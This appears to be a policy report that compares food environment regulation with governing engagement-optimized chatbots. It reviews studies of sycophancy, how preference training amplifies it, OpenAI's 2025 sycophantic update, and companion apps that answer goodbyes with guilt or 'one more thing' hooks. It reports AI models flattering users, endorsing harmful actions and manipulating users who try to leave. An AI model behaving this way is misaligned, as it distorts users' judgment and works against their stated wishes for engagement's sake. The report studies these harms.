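# Lessons from food environment regulation for governing engagement-optimized conversational AI

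## What food environment policy is, and what engagement-optimized assistants are

Food environment policy is the branch of public health that tries to improve what people eat by changing which products are on sale, how they are priced, labeled and advertised, and how shops are laid out. Researchers define the food environment broadly. *Food environment research in Canada*, a review of studies from 2010 to 2021, includes the physical, economic, policy and sociocultural surroundings that influence diet and nutrition. Governments have used such policies for decades, mostly to reduce obesity and related diseases, and researchers have measured the effects of many of them.

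An engagement-optimized assistant is a conversational AI that its maker has trained, tuned or designed in ways that raise time spent, messages sent or return visits. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which sustain a personal relationship with their user, are the obvious examples, but a general-purpose assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can also fit the description. The main worries about these products are sycophancy and emotional dependence. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Emotional dependence is continuing to rely on an assistant for emotional support even when doing so brings no benefit or crowds out other people. Food is a natural place to look for precedents because it is also legal and popular, and any harm it does builds up over many small choices.

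### From educating eaters to changing their surroundings

For a long time, the usual response to bad diets was to inform people about them. England is the best-documented case. In *Is Obesity Policy in England Fit for Purpose?*, Theis and White (2021) identified 689 policies in 14 government strategies published between 1992 and 2020. Obesity did not fall over those years. Of the 312 policies that could directly affect individuals, 43 percent relied on individual effort alone and 37 percent combined it with some change in surroundings. Only 19 percent changed the surroundings in a way that required little individual effort.

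A leaflet works only if someone notices it, understands it, feels moved to act on it, and has the money and time to buy and cook something else. Some people drop out at each step, the poorest and busiest first. A ban on advertising junk food doesn't depend on these steps. Even the 19 percent overstates how far English governments went, because 64 percent of those measures were voluntary for industry, which leaves about 22 compulsory ones in 28 years. Two of the 689 policies were taxes or other financial disincentives.

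This record of what governments tried can't prove that the untried measures would have worked. Only 24 percent of the policies included a plan for monitoring or evaluation, so nobody can reliably tell bad ideas from good ideas that ministries failed to carry out. Better evidence comes from studies designed to isolate cause and effect. *The impact of the consumer and neighbourhood food environment on dietary intake*, a systematic review of such studies, found that measures demanding little of people, such as discounts at the till or changes in what is within reach, tend to work better than informational ones such as front-of-pack labels. *Tackling the social determinants of childhood obesity in the United States* argues that personal and family factors influence behavior but do not explain why a whole population gets heavier over time. A nation's willpower is unlikely to have collapsed within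 a generation, whereas the food supply did change in that time.

Some researchers think the shift toward structural measures has gone too far. *The social production of the food environment*, a study of a Latin American metropolis, argues that purely structural measures also disappoint when they ignore people's skills and what a food means to them. For example, stocking dried lentils in a shop does little for someone who has never cooked them. English policy has still moved toward structural measures, though late. They made up more than half of the codable policies in the 2016 and 2018 strategies, and the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, a tax on sugary drinks, came from the same period.

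The tools available to a government come down to five levers.

- **Information:** labels, menu calorie counts and campaigns such as England's 5 A DAY.
- **Price:** taxes and subsidies. WHO's *Fiscal policies to promote healthy diets*, a guideline from the World Health Organization, treats affordability as a key determinant of the food environment.
- **Composition:** what is in the product. Changing it is called reformulation, and it comes first in the list of interventions in WHO's *Technical briefing for Appendix 3 of the Global Action Plan* (2022), with the removal of trans fats as an example.
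- **Marketing:** limits on advertising and promotion, above all to children.
- **Placement:** what shops and public canteens offer, and how prominently.

Researchers who grade governments use a slightly longer list. The index used in *Policy implementation and recommended actions to create healthy food environments*, a comparison of South Asian countries, separates public provision from retail and adds trade and investment. Governments use some levers far more than others. In a mapping of national policies across Europe, *Shaping food system governance* classified 19 percent as measures to improve the nutritional quality of the food supply, 15 percent as labelling, 3 percent as advertising restrictions and 1.2 percent (ten measures) as economic tools. These shares don't measure how strong the policies are, and one large tax may do more than fifty labelling rules.

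### How an assistant learns to please

A language model first learns to predict text, and its maker then trains it to behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence for ChatGPT. The company fine-tunes the model on good answers written by people or earlier models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Preference training is the part of this process that adjusts a model toward answers that people, or models imitating them, rate more highly.

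Training on human preferences usually starts with a person seeing two answers to the same prompt and picking one. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such picks, so that it can score far more answers than people could read. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula linking picks to scores, the chance that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. If raters choose an answer that goes along with a user's mistake 60 percent of the time and one that corrects it 40 percent, the agreeing answer gets a score about 0.4 higher.

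Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with a gap like that. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training on human ratings.) In the idealized case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is how hard the company optimizes, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a model went along with the user's mistake in 20 percent of its answers before training, the 60–40 preference raises that share to 27 percent at $\beta = 1$, 46 percent at $\beta = 3$ and 65 percent at $\beta = 5$, even though the raters' mild preference is the same at every setting. A model that had made the error just 1 percent of the time would reach about 7 percent at $\beta = 5$, so the damage is greatest where the model was unsure to begin with.

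If raters favor corrections, the same process makes the model more likely to correct users. To test whether real reward models score agreement or correction higher, Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user states or hints at something false and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. They scored all the answers with publicly available reward models, and agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When they then picked the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

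Raters perhaps prefer a wrong answer because it feels kinder or because they share the misconception. The format probably matters too, since a rater judges a short exchange on the spot and never learns what the flattered person did the following week. Such quick judgments favor warmth in the same way. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

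A team at Meta found mixed results when it graded three large sets of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, but ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement came in cases where the user was right, so agreement was appropriate. When moral or interpersonal claims were wrong, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in a set built to capture diverse values leaned slightly against it.

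So people have only a weak preference for flattery, but that is enough for the amplification to work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even a dataset full of users who are right could teach a model to agree. They also found two sources of sycophancy that involve no human rater. The first is AI judges, which companies increasingly use to grade answers against a written rubric. A rubric that favors supportiveness or empathy can also reward deference. In a small model, training on such rubrics left inappropriate agreement about 3 points higher than training on versions that played those values down. The team had picked values likely to show the effect, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how common it is. The second source is personalization. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models, with no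 further training. A ban on learning from thumbs-up clicks would not address either source.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI ran an A/B test of a handful of candidates for its next update, giving different versions to different groups of users. Users preferred one version and were more likely to return to it each day. The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that version was too eager to validate people and to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days.

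Choosing a release this way is another round of optimization, similar to picking the top-scoring answer from a batch, except that each candidate is a whole model and the score is whether people come back. In that update, the two stages compounded each other. OpenAI believes that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

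### Deliberate design and by-product

Some engagement features are deliberate. For example, a designer can write relationship-seeking into a companion's character, so that the assistant presents itself as a friend through simulated emotion, self-disclosure or signs of personal investment. An investigator might find that decision in a document. Sycophancy, however, can appear without anyone deciding on it. OpenAI says it did not intend the behavior of its 2025 update, and mildly biased ratings with enough optimization are sufficient to produce sycophancy through the mechanism above. A law against designing an assistant *in order to* foster dependence would therefore cover deliberate relationship-seeking but not unintended sycophancy.

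Some cases fall in between. OpenAI's own testers had said that the update felt off, but the company went ahead because of its test numbers. That is closer to knowledge than to intent, and proving even knowledge requires internal records. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, lists questions to ask, including whether the company ever tested how sycophantic and non-sycophantic behavior affect retention or conversion to paid accounts, and whether executives' pay depends on user growth or daily messages per user. These are open questions rather than accusations, but they indicate how much investigators would have to find out under an intent-based rule. England's drinks levy avoids this problem because it depends on how much sugar is in the drink, regardless of why the maker put it there.

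### What the money rewards

ChatGPT has a free version and paid versions at $8, $20 and $200 a month. A subscription business depends on renewals and on turning free users into paying ones, so it has a reason to track return visits even if it shows no ads. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

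Attachment also makes users more likely to renew their subscriptions. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre think tank, points out that people who leave a social network lose touch with friends, but they lose little by leaving a chatbot unless they have an emotional bond with it. When OpenAI retired an older model that some users had grown attached to, their protests led the company to restore it within days.

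Advertising adds a second motive. On January 16, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced tests of ads in the United States for adults on the free and $8 plans. The ads would be labeled, placed below the answer, and kept away from sensitive topics such as health and politics, and OpenAI promised that they would not influence answers. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported ad revenue running at $1 billion a year by the end of August. By October 21, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

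Goutbeek expects advertising to push assistants the way social media went, because a more agreeable and human-like assistant holds attention longer, and people tell it intimate things that make targeting more valuable. The logic is sound but still mostly a forecast. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its pilot had shown no effect on consumer trust metrics, which is mildly reassuring, but those metrics don't measure dependence. The sycophantic update also came months before the ads, so the problem can arise without advertising, though advertising may well make it worse.

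OpenAI pledged in the January announcement, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes a similar statement from the company. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged the pledge hard to keep and hard to measure. The pledge is also narrow, because a company can honor it while working to raise the number of people who come back every day. OpenAI says it tracks whether users return, as a sign that the product is useful.

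Some incentives discourage companies from maximizing engagement. Each message uses computing power, and a subscriber on a flat rate pays nothing extra for it, so the most profitable subscriber renews every month and seldom writes. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and the estimated cost of its computing that year at over $9 billion. Contrary Research, an investor's site, mentions users of coding tools who ran up more than $35,000 of usage in a month on a $200 plan. This is weak evidence about companionship, since a long evening of chat about a breakup uses far less computing. Computing costs probably give companies a real reason to limit heavy professional use but only a weak one to limit companionship. On an ad-supported plan that reason may disappear, because an extra message is also an extra chance to show an ad.

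Competition offers another check. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that the AI search company Perplexity gave up advertising over concerns about user trust, and that Anthropic's daily users rose 11 percent after it campaigned on keeping its assistant Claude free of ads. But staying ad-free removes only one motive to optimize for engagement, because both companies still need subscribers to renew.

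### Three research terms

Most evidence on food policy comes from observing what happened after a rule took effect, but simply comparing outcomes before and after is often misleading. An *interrupted time series* compares what happened after a policy with the trend expected without it. In a hypothetical town, quarterly sales of sugary drinks are falling steadily, from 100,000 liters to 98,000, 96,000 and then 94,000. A tax begins, and a year later quarterly sales are 80,000 liters. Sales have fallen by 14,000 liters, or 15 percent, since before the tax. But they would have fallen to 86,000 on the old trend, so the estimated effect of the tax is a reduction of 6,000 liters, or 7 percent. This estimate depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, which is the method's main weakness.

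Where some places are exempt from the policy, researchers can compare against those instead. *'Willpower' is not enough* describes a supermarket experiment that moved chocolate out of the most prominent spots before Easter. Chocolate sales rose by 12 percent in those stores and by 31 percent in similar stores with the usual layout. Without the comparison, the move would have looked like a failure. Growing use of assistants could likewise hide the effect of a rule on them.

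*Pass-through* is the share of a tax that buyers pay through a higher price. If a tax of 20 cents a liter raises the shelf price by 15 cents, pass-through is 75 percent, and the maker or the shop absorbs the other 5 cents. When pass-through is low, the tax gives buyers little reason to change what they buy, but it may still give the maker a reason to change the recipe.

*Substitution* is a shift by buyers or producers to something the rule does not cover. Nutrition Insight's *WHO urges broader food taxes to boost health* quotes the World Health Organization's warning that taxing a single nutrient, such as sugar, may lead people to consume more of something else, because they switch products or because manufacturers change the recipe. With assistants, a user might leave a regulated companion app for a general-purpose chatbot and continue the same relationship there. Researchers who measured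 only the hours spent in the companion app would miss this shift and conclude that the rule had worked.

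## Establishing that assistants foster dependence and distort judgment

Before regulating sycophancy or emotional dependence, a government needs evidence that they do harm and that enough people encounter them for the harm to matter. The second is easier to show. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults who matched the UK census profile. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. These users usually chose a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT (68 percent) rather than a product designed for companionship (5 percent).

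*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a US survey in which about 25 percent of users had turned to AI for emotional support. Such support makes up only about 3 percent of conversations on general-purpose assistants. Shi and colleagues argue that most people don't go looking for it. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is addressed to, gets a sympathetic answer, and comes back the next time something goes wrong.

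These figures measure use, and most use isn't dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 981 ChatGPT users a questionnaire about emotional dependence after a week of daily conversations, and the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analyzed over 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. None of these studies shows how many people are dependent, but even 1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 12 million people.

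### How often assistants side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the main measurement of sycophancy in personal matters. The researchers tested four proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o, and seven publicly downloadable models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On average, the 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

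Cheng and colleagues tested the models on three sets of prompts. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher. Some of that extra agreement may be harmless. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was at fault. All the posters had lost the vote, but the models still sided with them 51 percent of the time. The third set had 6,560 statements describing harmful conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47 percent of them.

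That last figure sounds worse than it is, because the percentages for the advice requests and the harmful statements count only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action. The typical model took a clear side on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed the action in roughly a tenth of all its replies, which is still too many but far less than half. Counting only explicit endorsements also misses replies that help with a bad plan without openly endorsing it. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that their findings held when they included implicit affirmation.

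GPT-4o is now an old model. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested newer models, though not the latest on sale, on similar Reddit conflicts. They sent the same prompts through the consumer apps and the API, the interface that developers use. The table gives the share of sycophantic responses, pooled over four kinds of sycophancy.

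| Model | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four kinds are validating the user, softening criticism and accepting the user's framing of events. All of these can be ordinary tact, so the pooled rates probably overstate the problem, and they aren't comparable with the 51 percent above. The fourth kind is harder to excuse. Klem and Peters described each conflict once from each side, and counted the model as sycophantic if both times it said the speaker wasn't at fault. ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API, while DeepSeek did it less often in the app (43 percent) than through the API (82 percent).

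Consumer apps add hidden instructions, memory and safety filters to the underlying model, and Klem and Peters can't tell which of these caused the difference between the app and API results. The difference still matters because an earlier review they cite found that 96 percent of 113 sycophancy studies had relied mainly on the API. For most products, published rates of sycophancy may therefore be lower than the rates the public encounters.

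Other kinds of sycophancy have become rarer. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran older tests, such as whether a model accepts a false premise or retracts a correct answer under pressure, on recent small and mid-sized models, and almost all the scores were zero. When the researchers gave one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten Reddit conflicts, it accepted the user's framing in half of them. The samples were tiny, but the contrast fits the larger study. Klem and Peters also cite an audit that found much weaker overt praise in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o.

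Newer models are not reliably less sycophantic, however. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. Companies seem to have mostly stopped their models from agreeing with plain factual errors. They have made less progress on stopping them from taking the user's side in a quarrel, where there is no agreed correct answer.

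### What agreement does to judgment

To find out whether this affects people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit voters had blamed the person they were playing. They then read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the voters. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot. Half had a chatbot that took their side, about as often as leading commercial products do, and half had one that did not.

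Participants rated how much they were in the right on a seven-point scale. Sycophantic replies raised that rating by 2.0 and 1.5 points in the imagined conflicts and by 1.0 point in the real ones. They lowered willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship by 1.5 and 1.0 points in the imagined conflicts and by 0.5 points in the real ones. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read a non-sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a sycophantic one. The effects shrank as the setting became more realistic, but a one-point change in the rating is still large for one short chat.

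Participants also liked the replies that had this effect on them. They rated sycophantic answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the source more, and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions. Ratings and return visits also favored OpenAI's sycophantic update in 2025.

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but sycophancy shifted their judgment about equally either way, which suggests that laws relying on disclosure may not prevent this effect. The first experiment compared a warm, human-like style with a flat, machine-like one and found no detectable difference in judgment, so a company could make its assistant sound less human without fixing the problem.

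These results have several limitations. The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The gap could therefore come from flattery making people more stubborn, criticism making them humbler, or both. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had really been at fault, so participants who became surer they were right may have been right. The experiments also measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologized. "Dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and a stated intention to return, which is much weaker than emotional dependence in the sense used here.

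In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, or to use no AI. By the end, people with the agreeable AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral AI. People with the agreeable AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7.

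These effects are small, and the researchers had labeled the satisfaction measure exploratory in advance. People with the agreeable AI didn't spend less time with others, and their intellectual humility didn't change. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at taking that person's perspective, than those who had a neutral conversation. This is in tension with the *Science* result, though both findings can be true because blaming someone else isn't the same as feeling in the right. Still, some of the gap in Cheng's experiments plausibly came from the critical replies helping participants.

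Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and pick one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic AI, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. People who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

Sycophancy is only one route to dependence. Kirk and colleagues studied another, relationship-seeking, with an unusually precise method. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers $v$ that captures the difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies. While the model was writing, they added a multiple of this vector to its internal state $h$:

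$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how strongly the model seeks a relationship with the user. At $\lambda = 0$ participants talked to Meta's unmodified Llama-3.1-70B. At $\lambda = +1$ its replies expressed emotion, claimed lived experience and showed investment in the user, and at $\lambda = -1$ they were cold and formal. A check with 297 people confirmed that replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as $\lambda$ rose, without becoming less coherent. A written instruction to "be friendly" gives much less control, and a user can override it in conversation.

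The trials involved 3,534 UK adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of five versions about either personal and emotional topics or UK politics, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

At first, participants rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, about half because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and the rest because they warmed to the relationship-avoiding ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed throughout. Preference training relies on ratings of short exchanges, when relationship-seeking looks best, so it will tend to overstate how much people want it in the long run.

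Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, a measure they call separation distress. It was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions. It also rose by about 2 points a week across every group, and somewhat faster the more relationship-seeking the model was. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Participants with relationship-seeking versions also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

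At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 percent did. People who had talked to it for a month were twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had talked to it once. But on average, participants were no more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones, so this measure only partly supports the theory.

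Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking, around $\lambda = 0.5$, and fell at the top of the range, where the model probably came across as fake. Kirk and colleagues then scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28, so commercial models were below the peak but moving toward it.

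Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to repeat it. The two usually rise and fall together. When wanting grows while liking shrinks, the pattern resembles addiction and invites comparison with engineered food. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how the two changed over the month, and found that 23 percent wanted the AI more while liking it less. Both rose for 45 percent of participants, both fell for 18 percent, and 14 percent came to like the AI more without wanting it more.

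To show how much of this relationship-seeking caused, the researchers use the *number needed to harm*, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must encounter a risk for one additional person to be affected, and it equals 1 divided by the difference in risk:

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{p_{\text{exposed}} - p_{\text{unexposed}}}$$

For every 23 people who used relationship-seeking versions rather than relationship-avoiding ones, one more person showed the pattern. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of about 25 percent with relationship-seeking versions and 21 percent with relationship-avoiding ones. Among people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional conversations, there was one additional case for every 11 people, or roughly 27 percent compared with 18 percent.

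For a regulator, the difference of 4 to 9 percentage points is more useful than the 23 percent, because it is what a change in design might prevent. Most of the 23 percent would apparently have shown the pattern with a cold and formal model too, so the figure does not measure how many people relationship-seeking made dependent. Some surely show it by chance, since sorting people by whether two uncertain trend lines point up or down will put somebody in every group. The pattern is also not a diagnosis. If it turned out to predict real trouble, a difference of this size across hundreds of millions of users would be a serious public health problem, but four weeks is too short to know whether it does.

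Kirk and colleagues found no lasting improvement in wellbeing, the benefit a defender of companionship would hope for. Relationship-seeking versions of the assistant improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. They made no detectable difference on standard questionnaires covering depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects in either direction. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The comparison with the single-conversation group, though not randomized, suggests that political conversations helped a little and emotional ones had no effect. The findings look more like evidence of a habit that takes up time and brings little benefit, and they do not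 demonstrate lasting harm to the average user.

### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

Llama-3.1-70B is a research stand-in, whereas Fang and colleagues, working with OpenAI, tested ChatGPT itself, which then ran on GPT-4o. Their 981 participants talked to it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

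Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socializing with other people. The study had no comparison group that used no AI, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the seasons as other possible causes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. This is the finding that legislators are most likely to hear about, but it is one of the weakest because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use. A participant whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more.

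The randomized parts of the trial gave less consistent results. For the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice reported less emotional dependence than people with text, the opposite of what one would expect if human-like features create dependence. But adjusting for time spent may hide part of the effect, because the engaging voice led people to talk for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and longer use was associated with worse outcomes. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than free-choice ones did.

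In the same trial, reported by Shi and colleagues, participants said at the start and end whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3 percent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. Among those free to choose their topic, preference for a human fell by 5.4 percent and preference for AI rose by 9.5 percent. Preferences barely changed among those with non-personal topics.

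The comparison between topics partly makes up for the missing control group. Holidays and seasons would have affected everyone, whatever they discussed, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift. Only five minutes a day with an ordinary assistant was enough. But the question was hypothetical, and nobody checked whom participants later confided in. People who had just found that ChatGPT is decent at discussing personal problems might reasonably express more preference for it. A regulator who treats that preference as dependence would misread this trial, because scores on the dependence questionnaire didn't rise with it.

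### Replies that discourage leaving

Companion apps offer more direct evidence of harmful design. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what happens when a user says goodbye. They ran 200 conversations on each of six apps, in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two people read each reply to the goodbye and marked those that used guilt, pressure, a teasing hint of something still to come, or a pretense of physically holding the user back.

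Across five popular apps, 37.4 percent of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.AI and 13.5 on Chai. A sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, had none. The results for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI depend partly on which popular characters the researchers picked. Even so, the result for Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can avoid these replies.

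In an experiment testing whether the tactics work, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. If the chatbot answered that it wanted to say one more thing first, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics also kept people longer, but their effects were smaller. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer. After the "one more thing" reply, curiosity led people to stay longer and send more messages. Enjoyment didn't explain either effect. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

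A minute and a half doesn't amount to dependence, and participants in a paid study may be more patient than real users. In another experiment, people exposed to these tactics were more inclined to stop using the app and to complain about it, so the tactics may even drive customers away. The evidence is useful because it shows a product working against what the user has said they want, a harm that can be identified without a contested scale.

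### Following users for a year

All of these trials lasted a month at most. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and followed up about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start tended to use it more intensively, and more for companionship, at follow-up. Heavier use at follow-up was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was associated with lower wellbeing.

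The associations are very small. Users one standard deviation higher in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with wellbeing about 0.15 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a wellbeing difference of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, too small for anyone to notice. Use at the start of the study had no significant direct link to wellbeing a year later.

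Zhang and colleagues measured in-person time only at the second survey, so they can't show whether using Character.AI led people to lose touch with friends or losing touch led them to Character.AI. Only 439 people, or 37 percent, answered the second survey, mainly because many had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had reported lower wellbeing and less intensive use at the start than those who didn't. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but no correction can show whether the heaviest users who dropped out did well or badly. Of those who did return, 108 had stopped using the chatbots altogether, so heavy use doesn't leave everyone unable to stop.

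### Evidence of benefit

Companies will point to research finding that companions help, and some of it is good. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews experiments, including his own, in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness. It helped more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Over a week of use, the relief came back each day but did not build up. Feeling heard seems to be the main reason it works.

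Longer-lasting benefits are also possible. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing relative to students without the app. In a survey of Replika users, 3 percent said it had helped keep them from suicide. That figure is self-reported and has no comparison group, but regulators can't ignore it, because a rule that makes companions useless would take away something these users say helped them. De Freitas also points out that the leading studies on whether AI replaces human company, including a four-week trial and a 12-month panel, did not include a group without AI.

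The value of a conversation with an AI companion depends largely on what it replaces. An hour with a companion is probably better than an hour alone with YouTube, but it may be a poor substitute for time with a friend. In one study that De Freitas cites, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The comparison somewhat favored the human peers, because each pair had briefly met in person beforehand.

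The findings of benefit and harm conflict less than they first appear to. The loneliness experiments measured relief over minutes or days, and Kirk and colleagues also found that mood improved right after a conversation. But over a month, their participants gained nothing measurable from the relationship-seeking itself. The wellness study suggests that a companion can do better when its maker designs it to. A rule could therefore target guilt-inducing goodbyes, or a model's claims to have feelings, without stopping users from feeling heard.

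## Checking how far the comparison with food holds

Food policy is based on the assumption that people overeat partly because of how companies make their products. If that assumption is wrong, regulators of AI assistants can learn little from food policy.

### Whether food design makes people eat more

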